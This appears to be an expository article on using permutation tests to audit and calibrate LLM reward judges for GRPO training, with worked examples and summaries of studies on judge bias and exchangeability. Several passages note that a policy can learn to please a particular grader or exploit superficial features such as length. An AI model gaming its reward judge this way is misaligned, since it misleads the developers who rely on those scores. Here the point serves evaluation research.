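# Permutation null distributions for calibrating LLM reward judges

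## What are reward judges and permutation tests?

A reward judge is a learned model that grades another language model's answers during training, and the grades serve as the reward for the model being trained. Developers use reward judges because many tasks have no answer key, but the judges make mistakes. A permutation test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a pattern in data is stronger than chance would produce. The analyst shuffles the labels on the data, recomputes the result for each shuffle, and sees where the real result falls among the shuffled ones. Permutation tests assume very little about the distribution of the scores, so they are a natural candidate for checking a judge whose scores follow no known distribution. Whether they can show how far to trust a judge, or limit how many bad answers earn a good reward, depends on how both the judge and the test work.

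### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating three steps. The model, called the policy, answers a prompt, a judge or a program scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, introduced a popular version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's score with the scores of the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

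For each prompt the policy samples a group of G answers, or rollouts. The judge scores every rollout, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 in its experiments.

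Suppose a judge scores a group of six rollouts out of 10. The three correct answers get 9, 8 and 7, and the three wrong ones get 6, 4 and 2. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.38, so the correct answers get advantages of 1.26, 0.84 and 0.42, and the wrong ones get 0, −0.84 and −1.68. If the judge had given the worst answer a 9 instead of a 2, the mean would have risen to about 7.2, and the correct answer that scored 7 would have had a negative advantage.

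If all rollouts score the same, the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the computation stable. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

Two properties of the formula matter for calibrating a judge. First, adding two points to every score in a group, or doubling every score, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that overscores every answer equally does no harm under GRPO. The harm comes from overscoring wrong answers in particular. Second, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. Suppose five rollouts score 7.0 and a sixth scores 7.1. The sixth gets an advantage of about 2.24, the same as it would get with a score of 10. GRPO does not check whether the gap of 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality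 or noise in the judge.

Reward judges differ in how they arrive at a score. A trained reward model is a network that developers have fitted to examples of good and bad answers, typically comparisons between answers to the same question, and that outputs a bare number. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with an instruction to grade. A rubric judge is a prompted judge that works from a checklist written for the particular prompt. (When a program can check the final answer against a key, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the same advantage formula applies but no judge is involved.)

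A good example of the prompted and rubric forms side by side comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, 16 rollouts per prompt. Their plain judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10. Their rubric judge worked from 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and in one variant the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met:

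r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses one optional criterion earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. In another variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

That single-rating variant did best overall. It beat the plain judge by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The 7% figure is probably more trustworthy because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from learning to score well with that particular grader. Gunjal and colleagues also repeat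 the standard complaint that trained reward models overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting.

The judge need not be a stronger model than the policy. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, which answers True or False for each criterion. Judge rewards are also used in mathematics, even though answer keys exist there. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes GRPO with an added LLM reward as a baseline. By the reported margins, this baseline scored 2.3 points higher than GRPO with outcome rewards alone, averaged over five benchmarks.

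### The permutation test

Someone with an answer key might want to know whether the judge's scores for the six rollouts are related to correctness. The correct answers scored higher, but with only six answers, that could be luck.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that correctness makes no difference to the score, so the judge would have given the same six scores however the labels "correct" and "wrong" had been assigned. The next step is to choose a statistic, a single number that should be large if the null hypothesis is false. We can use the difference in mean score between correct and wrong answers. The correct answers average 8 and the wrong ones 4, so the observed value is 4.

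If the tags are unrelated to the scores, every way of assigning three "correct" tags to the six scores was equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and the analyst can compute the statistic for all of them.

| Difference in means | Scores tagged "correct" | Labelings |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 9, 8, 7 (observed) | 1 |
| 3.33 | 9, 8, 6 | 1 |
| 2.67 | 9, 7, 6 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 9, 8, 4; 8, 7, 6 | 2 |
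| 1.33 | 9, 7, 4 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 9, 8, 2; 9, 6, 4; 8, 7, 4 | 3 |
| 0.00 | 9, 7, 2; 8, 6, 4 | 2 |
| −0.67 | 9, 6, 2; 8, 7, 2; 7, 6, 4 | 3 |
| −1.33 | 8, 6, 2 | 1 |
| −2.00 | 9, 4, 2; 7, 6, 2 | 2 |
| −2.67 | 8, 4, 2 | 1 |
| −3.33 | 7, 4, 2 | 1 |
| −4.00 | 6, 4, 2 | 1 |

These 20 values form the null distribution, which is the distribution of the statistic when only chance is at work. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the observed one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed value. Only one labeling reaches 4, so p = 1/20, or 0.05. Swapping the scores of 7 and 6 would reduce the difference to 3.33 and raise the p-value to 2/20. An analyst who would have found a preference for wrong answers equally notable should count both ends of the table, which gives 2/20 for the original scores.

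The p-value is how often a judge whose scores are unrelated to correctness would separate these answers at least this well. It is easy to misread as the probability that the judge's scores are unrelated to correctness, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

Six answers are very few. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1956) pointed out that with six items, three of each kind, even a perfect result happens by chance 5 times in 100, so the experiment is useless to anyone who wants stronger evidence than that. Four of each kind give 70 possible labelings, and six of each give 924. A group of 16 rollouts with eight correct has 12,870, and a group of 64 with half correct has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, far too many to list.

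For large groups the analyst draws B random labelings instead and counts the number c whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula adds one to both c and B because the observed labeling is itself one of the possible labelings. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is a draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, and the chance of a rank this high or higher is (c + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise explains that the plain proportion is already correct when the draws include the unshuffled data.

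Leaving the ones out usually makes the test reject true null hypotheses too often, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed, even though c/B is an unbiased estimate of the proportion that a full enumeration would give. With 20 random shuffles and a 5% threshold, the real error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. More shuffles shrink the excess, but c/B can still be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for the number of tests. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. The same mistake is easy to make in training runs that score thousands of rollouts. The corrected formula is slightly conservative when the same labeling can come up twice. With about 1,000 distinct labelings, it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by around 2%.

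### Two kinds of false positive and two kinds of calibration

People who build judges and people who run statistical tests use some of the same words to mean different things, and what follows depends on keeping those meanings separate.

A judge false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts any answer it scores 6 or higher. In the group of six, it accepts all three correct answers and one of the three wrong ones, so its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 1/3. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 2/3. A J of 1 means the judge makes no errors, and a J of 0 means it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its decisions carry no information about correctness. Raising the threshold to 7 would raise J to 1 in this group.

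A test false positive, or Type I error, occurs when the test rejects a true null hypothesis. The mistake is about a claim regarding the judge, such as "the scores are related to correctness", not about any individual answer. If an analyst rejects the null whenever p is 0.05 or less, a judge whose scores carry no information about correctness will pass up to one time in 20.

Controlling one of these error rates does not control the other. If a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 correct answers and 500 of 1,000 wrong ones, the permutation p-value is a few in a million, so the scores are almost certainly related to correctness. Yet J is only 0.1, and the judge still accepts half of the wrong answers. Conversely, if a judge perfectly ranks two correct answers above two wrong ones, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, because there are only six possible labelings.

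"Calibration" also has two meanings. Score calibration means mapping a judge's scores to the quality they stand for. If 0.8 is meant as a probability of being correct, then about 80% of the answers with that score should be correct. Establishing this requires trusted labels. Calibration with a permutation test means using a reference distribution that shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

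A test's reference distribution can be perfectly calibrated even when the scores are poor measures of quality. For example, dividing the six scores by 10 and adding 8 gives 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 for the correct answers and 8.6, 8.4 and 8.2 for the wrong ones. The p-value is still 1/20 and the GRPO advantages are unchanged, but every wrong answer now looks excellent, and a rule that accepts any score above 8 would accept all six answers.

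### Where the validity comes from

Fisher set out the logic in 1935 with an experiment on a lady who claimed she could taste whether milk or tea had gone into the cup first. She received eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and had to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 possible choices, so a guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right. Around the same time, E. J. G. Pitman developed the two-sample comparison that the six-score example follows. Pitman's *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* includes an example that compares four measurements with five. There are 126 ways to split the nine numbers, and the actual split has the fifth-largest gap in means, so the p-value is 5/126, about 0.04. Pitman described the procedure as a trial in which the null hypothesis is that "the statistician is guilty" of attaching irrelevant labels to the data.

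Random assignment justifies treating all labelings as equally likely. In the tea experiment, the experimenter randomized the order of the cups, so even if the lady had a fixed habit of choosing certain positions, the order would match her choice only once in 70 times. Fisher gave an example of what can happen without randomization. If every milk-first cup also had sugar in it, a taster who could not detect the milk would still tend to group the cups correctly, and would succeed in 35 trials out of 70.

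Without random assignment, the same arithmetic rests on an assumption. Fisher also imagined comparing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen by shuffling the nationalities. Nobody assigns nationality at random, so the shuffle is legitimate only if the men are random samples from their populations. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, reserve "randomization test" for tests that rely on actual random assignment and "permutation test" for those that assume random sampling. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, traces "randomization test" to 1937 and "permutation test" to 1952, and finds that authors still use the terms in conflicting ways. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, helpfully use "permutation" to describe how the analyst computes the p-value and "randomization" to describe what justifies it, so one test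 can be both.

The difference can change the p-value a great deal. Zhang and Zhao reanalyzed a trial in which six wards of an Australian hospital lost their weekend allied health services one after another, in random order. They asked whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards, the only thing the trial had randomized, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in means. Shuffles that moved patients between months or wards, whether or not they also shuffled the order of the wards, gave 0.003 or less for the same data and statistic. Those smaller p-values depended on treating months and wards as interchangeable, even though the wards had different specialties.

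The p-value of 1/20 in the six-score example is less well justified than Fisher's, because nobody assigned correctness to the rollouts at random. It relies on exchangeability, the assumption that if the null hypothesis is true, reordering the scores would leave their joint distribution unchanged. This is fairly plausible for independent rollouts from one prompt that the judge scores separately, but much less plausible when the scores come from prompts of different difficulty. A researcher who flips a coin to decide which of two answers the judge reads first can test for an effect of reading order without that assumption, because the order is randomized, as it was for Fisher's teacups.

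## What can be shuffled, and what does each shuffle test?

In the six-score example, the analyst shuffled the labels "correct" and "wrong" among six answers to one prompt. A real audit of a reward judge covers many prompts and often several versions of the judge, so the analyst must choose what to shuffle. That choice determines the null hypothesis, so two ways of shuffling the same data can lead to opposite conclusions even with the same statistic.

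| What the analyst shuffles | Data needed | Typical statistic | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, across all prompts | Judge scores and human labels | Correlation between the two | Every assignment of labels to answers is equally likely | Scores track quality, or only track which prompts get good answers |
| Human labels, within each prompt | The same, with two or more answers per prompt | The same correlation, or the average correlation within prompts | Within each prompt, every assignment of labels to answers is equally likely | The judge ranks answers to one prompt better than chance |
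| Responses, across prompts | Prompts, responses and new judge calls | Total score of the pairs | Dealing the responses to the prompts at random would give the same distribution of scores | The score depends on whether the response fits the prompt |
| Condition labels, within matched sets or a pooled sample | Scores or outputs under each condition | Range of the condition means, or distance between two samples | The condition does not affect the distribution of outputs | The condition changes the outputs |
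| Presentation order | Pairs judged in random order, or in both orders | First-slot wins minus second-slot wins | Each answer is as likely to win in either slot | Position affects the verdict |
| Signs of paired differences | Scores before and after a change | Mean difference | Swapping "before" and "after" in any pair leaves the joint distribution unchanged | The change moves scores in a consistent direction |

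### Labels across prompts and within prompts

For a global test, the analyst pools the answers to all prompts, correlates the human labels with the judge's scores, and then shuffles the labels across the whole pool. A within-prompt test can use the same data and correlation, but the analyst shuffles labels only among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose there are six prompts with two answers each. A human ranks all twelve answers from 12 (best) down to 1, and the judge's scores give a ranking too.

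| Prompt | Human ranks | Judge ranks | Does the judge order the pair correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 12, 11 | 12, 11 | Yes |
| B | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | No |
| C | 8, 7 | 8, 7 | Yes |
| D | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | No |
| E | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | Yes |
| F (hardest) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | No |

This judge's scores identify exactly which prompts are easy, but they order only three of the six pairs correctly, the number expected from random guessing. The Spearman correlation (the correlation between the two sets of ranks) is 0.98.

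There are 479,001,600 ways to assign twelve ranks to twelve answers, and 161 of them give a correlation at least this high, so the global p-value is about 3 in 10 million. Shuffling within prompts allows only 2⁶ = 64 assignments, and 42 of them put at least three pairs in the right order, so the p-value is 42/64, or 0.66. Six pairs are enough to produce a low p-value, since a judge that ordered all six correctly would have had a p-value of 1/64, or 0.016.

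The two tests disagree because they compare the observed correlation of 0.98 with different null distributions. Global shuffles break the link between the prompt and the label, so their correlations center on zero. Within-prompt shuffles keep that link, and all 64 of their correlations lie between 0.96 and 1. The observed value is in the middle of that range.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic metrics for machine translation, including a deliberately useless control that scored each translation from the source text alone. Across all English-to-German translations, the control's correlation with human scores was 0.262, which placed it 13th, ahead of established metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore. Among translations of the same source text, its correlation was zero because it gave them all the same score.

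Labels can also be shuffled within blocks other than prompts. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models and people agree about how harmful a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions would be. The Spearman correlation was 0.71, but this could have arisen only because both rated medical questions as riskier than trivia. They therefore shuffled the model scores within 38 groups, defined by source dataset and by whether the question was answerable. None of 9,999 shuffles reached 0.71, so p = 0.0001. The agreement therefore extends to individual questions within a group, although the 0.71 also includes any agreement about differences between groups.

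### How much the difference matters

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the best measurement of this gap for LLM judges. Landesberg studied best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference quality labels.

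The correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from the scores and labels agreeing on which prompts had good answers. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties.

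Landesberg measured the practical value of the scores by the share of the possible gain that they recovered:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

The judge recovered 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four. The confidence interval for the within-prompt correlation is 0.23 to 0.30, so a within-prompt permutation test on these data would almost certainly reject its null hypothesis despite the low recovery.

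Some of the lost signal was recoverable. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg compared separate scores with a prompt that showed the judge both answers and asked which was better. Direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. It was right on 78.5% of the pairs where the separate scores tied but the labels did not, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not express. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores when Landesberg compared all four answers pairwise under a fixed token budget.

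The result also depends on the judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 69.4% (GPT-5.2) across five judges, and all five had a higher correlation globally than within prompts. Calibrating the scores without changing their order raised the global correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve recovery.

GRPO depends on the within-prompt signal, because raising all the scores for a prompt equally leaves the advantages unchanged. If each pair in the twelve-answer example were a GRPO group, every group would have advantages of +1 and −1. Three groups would push the policy toward the better answer and three toward the worse one, despite a correlation of 0.98. Two tied rollouts would get the same advantage even if one were right and the other wrong.

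Landesberg ran no training, so applying the result to GRPO is an inference. It seems a safe one, since best-of-n selection and GRPO both depend on comparisons within a prompt. Within-prompt correlation is more relevant to GRPO than recovery is, though, because GRPO uses the whole group of answers and best-of-n uses only the top one. The candidates in the main study also came from different models and system prompts. A GRPO group comes from a single policy, so its rollouts may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot with several samples from one model, the global correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so its results are a reason for caution rather than a reliable estimate.

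The within-prompt test suits GRPO, but a developer who filters a large dataset down to its best responses has to compare scores across prompts. The global signal is useful for that, so the global test is the suitable one. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top-scoring 30% of such a dataset, with and without subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference responses. The subtraction didn't change any within-prompt ranking, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

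### Responses paired with the wrong prompts

An analyst without human labels can test whether a judge's scores depend on the prompt by pairing each response with a different prompt, scoring the mismatched pairs, and comparing their total score with that of the real pairs. Unlike the label shuffles, this test requires new judge calls, because the judge has not yet scored the mismatched pairs.

Let s(x, y) be the judge's score for response y to prompt x. The observed statistic is Σ s(xᵢ, yᵢ), and each shuffle π gives Σ s(xᵢ, yπ(i)). If the score is just a(x) + b(y), with one part for the prompt and one for the response, every shuffle gives the same total and p = 1. The test therefore never rejects the null for a judge that favors easy prompts and long responses but ignores whether the response fits the prompt. A rejection shows that the judge responds to that fit.

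A judge can pass this test by detecting that a response about tax law doesn't fit a prompt about poetry, even if it can't tell a good poem from a bad one. The test is more informative when the mismatches are harder to detect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski re-scored responses under random prompts, prompts of similar length, and the prompts closest to the original in wording or meaning.

They also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. The scores still clustered by original prompt, so part of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from the response text. But the correlation between average scores and average human ratings across prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, which suggests that the judges needed the real prompt to tell which prompts had good answers. Some training methods use the gap between matched and mismatched pairs as the reward.

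### Condition labels

Many audits test whether a judge's output depends on something the developer has varied, such as the wording of the grading instructions or a name in the text. The cleanest design uses matched sets, which contain the same item under every condition.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, used matched sets to ask whether language models treat people differently when they screen job applicants, recommend loans or triage patients. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and presented each one under six kinds of name, coded for race and gender. In their model,

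score = overall mean + profile effect + group effect + noise

and the null hypothesis is that the group effect is the same for all six groups. The six versions of a profile share a profile effect, and the noise is independent from call to call. If the null hypothesis is true, every assignment of the six group labels to a profile's six scores is therefore equally likely. Shuffling the labels separately within each profile gives an exact test for any statistic, whatever the shape of the noise. A shuffle across profiles would mix strong candidates with weak ones and throw away the matching.

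Morla and colleagues used the gap between the highest and lowest of the six group means as their statistic. Of 34 tests on four models, four remained significant after correction for multiple testing, all in hiring. In those four, white-male-coded names had the lowest mean, and the gap was 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. A rejection shows only that the labels matter somewhere, and they point out that picking out the lowest group afterward has no error control of its own. The same design would work for a reward judge, using several versions of each answer that differ only in formatting or tone.

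Where there are no matched sets, the analyst can pool two samples and shuffle the labels that record which sample each output came from. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a version for free text called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has four steps:

1. Draw k outputs from the original prompt and k from a changed prompt.
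2. Convert each output to an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the similarities among the original outputs and between the original and changed outputs.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions.
4. Pool the 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each split.

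The null hypothesis is that both prompts produce the same distribution of outputs. The shuffle has to move whole outputs rather than individual similarities, because similarities that share an output are correlated and therefore not exchangeable, even when the null hypothesis is true.

Rauba and colleagues tried this on a medical question by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor". None of the four medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's answers, but "comedian" did. Smaller models were more erratic. For example, Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted for "doctor" but not for "comedian".

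A rejection shows a change in meaning that the embedding captures. If the test does not reject, the outputs may still differ in ways the embedding does not capture. This is a serious limitation for judges, because a critique that ends in 7 out of 10 may have almost the same embedding as one that ends in 6. For an analyst who cares about the reward, it is better to compare the scores directly.

The same approach can check whether the judge is still the same model. A developer who pays for a judge through an API cannot see whether the provider has replaced it during training. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a suspect endpoint with a trusted copy by asking both to choose among equivalent tools in 20 situations, 50 times each. They shuffled the endpoint labels within each situation and used the squared distance between the two sets of choice frequencies as the statistic.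 The test rejected the null hypothesis for all 630 pairs of different models and for none of 36 comparisons of a model with itself. It also rejected 7% of the time when the model was the same but the provider had added a system prompt. Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false positives because they are testing whether the model changed, but the null hypothesis is that the two endpoints behave identically, and an added prompt can make that false.

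### Presentation order

Judges that compare two answers often favor one position. The strict null hypothesis is that the judge would pick the same answer in either order. Under this hypothesis, if a coin flip decides the order, the answer in the first position should win about half the time.

That null is too strict for a judge whose verdicts vary from call to call. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of 1,200 pairs when the order was swapped, choosing the same slot both times. Some of those reversals could be noise. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate image edits, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, against 10.5% when it saw the same input again. Without the repeated queries, there would be no way to tell that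 most of its reversals were due to order.

A better null hypothesis is that each answer has the same probability of winning in both orders. Reversals should then split evenly between pairs where the first slot wins twice and pairs where the second slot wins twice. If 60 pairs reverse, a split of 32 to 28 is unremarkable, but 50 to 10 would be strong evidence of a preference for the first slot.

The analyst has to track whether a label refers to a slot or to an answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports that response A won the majority of 50 trials on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.024) and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini (p = 0.458). The paper describes A as the response presented first, but the order was random in each trial, and on the median question only 4% to 6% of trials went against the majority. If A meant the first slot, a judge that followed content would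 have picked A in about half the trials on each question. Either these judges mostly ignored content, or A was a fixed answer and its 21 wins with GPT-4o-mini may reflect its quality.

An overall test can also miss order effects that cancel out. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, randomized the order of 102 pairs and found no significant overall effect for Qwen2.5-32B (p = 0.19). But under a neutral instruction, the judge chose the better answer 87% of the time in one order and 78% in the other. Under a stricter instruction, the order effect reversed, and the figures were 46% and 72%. A test for the interaction between order and instruction gave p = 0.00004. The same judge declared a tie on all 102 pairs of identical answers under both instructions, so a test with identical answers would have missed this effect.

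Most judges in GRPO score one answer at a time, but the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores can also affect them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes judges that favor certain positions in the list on a five-point rubric. If the scores rotate evenly through the positions, an unbiased judge should choose each position 20% of the time. Rotation removes the bias from the average score, but it reliably improved agreement with people only for the most biased judges.

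### Signs of paired differences

Suppose a developer adds headings to each of eight answers without changing the content, and the judge scores both versions. Each answer yields one difference, the score after minus the score before. If the headings don't affect the scores, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the analyst can flip the signs at random and recompute the mean. If all eight scores rise, only one of the 256 sign patterns gives a mean as high as the real one, so p = 1/256. The test is convenient for auditing reward models because it needs no human labels.

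The same calculation can compare two systems. In *Autorubric* (2026), two research assistants answered the same 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, one assistant scored 0.073 higher on average (p = 0.003). With Gemini 3 Flash, its lead was 0.039 (p = 0.219). A low p-value here applies only to one judge's scores, and another judge's scores may not show the same difference.

A sign-flip test detects only changes in a consistent direction. If headings raise half of the scores by two points and lower the other half by two, the mean change is zero and the test detects no effect, even though every score has changed. The test can also reject when headings have no effect on GRPO advantages, which happens if every rollout in a group has headings and all the scores rise equally. Headings distort training when only some of the rollouts in a group have them.

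### Statistics that a shuffle cannot change

A valid shuffle tests nothing if the statistic doesn't depend on which label goes with which score. For example, reassigning labels among the scores 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 and 2 leaves the maximum at 9, the minimum at 2, the mean at 6 and the standard deviation at 2.38. If the statistic depends only on these numbers, every shuffle ties with the observed value. The count c then equals the number of shuffles, B, and p = (B + 1)/(B + 1) = 1 whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

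Morla and colleagues proved that shuffling labels within a matched set cannot change the mean absolute score difference, a popular fairness measure, so their software does not run the test on it. Despite its name, this measure is the highest score in each set minus the lowest, averaged over the sets. Shuffling does change the gap between group means, because that gap depends on whether the same group scores higher in set after set.

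Suppose ten profiles each score four points higher under name B than under name A. The average within-set range is 4 for all 1,024 ways of swapping the names, so p = 1. The mean for name B is also 4 points higher than the mean for name A, but only the real labeling gives a lead that large, so p = 1/1,024. If each name instead led by four points in five profiles, the average range would still be 4, but the difference between the means would be zero. Two of the 34 results in *AgentFairBench* resembled this last pattern. The scores varied more across names than expected from the model's noise, but no group was consistently ahead, and the adjusted p-values were 0.667 and 1.

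Comparing the range with a noise level instead can also mislead, because the expected range grows with the number of scores. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* compared the range of six scores with the difference between two repeated runs and found a ratio of about 2.4, which looked like bias. But six draws from a normal distribution have an expected range 2.25 times the expected gap between two draws, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two.

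Other shuffles have the same limitation. Sign flips cannot change the average absolute difference, so that statistic cannot show that a change makes scores less stable. A spread can be a good statistic if it is computed from totals or averages that the shuffle alters. For example, *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of code speed, shuffles which model wrote which solution within each cell and then recomputes the spread of the models' overall ratings.

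To test whether the spread of scores in a GRPO group is more than judge noise, a developer needs several scores per rollout. With only one score each, shuffling never changes the group's standard deviation. If the judge scores each of six rollouts five times, the developer can shuffle the 30 scores among the rollouts and use the range of the six averages as the statistic. The null hypothesis is that all six rollouts have the same distribution of scores. A rejection shows that the judge consistently scores some rollouts higher than others, though the higher-scoring rollouts may not be better.

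## When are judge scores exchangeable?

A permutation p-value is trustworthy only if the shuffled data sets were as likely as the real one. Reward judge scores often violate this condition, mostly because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

### Why exchangeability makes the p-value valid

The formal definition comes from probability theory, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state it as follows. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the positions 1 to n,

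(Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(n)) have the same joint distribution.

Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. Two scores that are always equal are exchangeable, since swapping them changes nothing.

Let T be the test statistic, and let p be the share of the n! orderings of the data whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that p is at most α is itself at most α, for any α. The proof takes three steps:

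1. Take any fixed set of n scores and rank its n! orderings by T, from highest to lowest. The ordering in place k has a p-value of at least k/n!, and ties can only raise it. So at most a share α of the orderings have a p-value of α or less.
2. If the data are exchangeable, putting them in a random order before the test does not change the distribution of the p-value.
3. After that random reordering, every ordering of the observed scores is equally likely. By step 1, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α. This is true for every possible set of scores, so it is true overall.

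This guarantee doesn't require a large sample or a particular distribution of scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the same guarantee for tests that use random shuffles and add one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value.

The proof places two conditions on the analyst. First, T must be the same function for the real data and for every shuffle, including any choices the analyst makes after seeing the labels. A developer who tries eight grading prompts and keeps the one whose scores best match the labels has to repeat that search for every shuffle. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated the effect of skipping this step with prediction models for wearable sensors. Picking the best of eight models and shuffling only afterward rejected 24% of true null hypotheses at a nominal 5% level, while repeating the search inside each shuffle rejected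 4%. These rates are rough because each comes from 25 to 30 simulated studies, but the direction of the difference matches the proof.

Second, the allowed shuffles must form a closed set, so that one allowed shuffle followed by another is also allowed. Otherwise different orderings face different comparison sets, and the ranking in step 1 fails. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a small counterexample with four independent scores, where T is the sum of the first two. The allowed shuffles are the original order and two that exchange the first pair with the last pair. Under a true null hypothesis, the first pair has the larger sum half the time, so neither exchange reaches the observed value and p = 1/3. A valid test would give a p-value that low at most a third of the time. Adding the missing shuffle, which swaps the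 scores inside each pair, raises that p-value to 1/2 and makes the test valid.

Shuffling all the scores, or all the scores within each prompt, always meets this condition. Keeping only the shuffles that move exactly half of the labels violates it. Ramdas and colleagues correct such tests by drawing one allowed shuffle at random and measuring the others relative to it.

### Rollouts, prompts and checkpoints

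Rollouts for a prompt are exchangeable given that prompt if one fixed policy draws them independently. Their scores are also exchangeable if the judge scores each rollout in a fresh context with the same instructions. An ordinary GRPO group meets these conditions. Scores may not be exchangeable if the judge reads several rollouts in one context, because a rollout's position may then affect its score.

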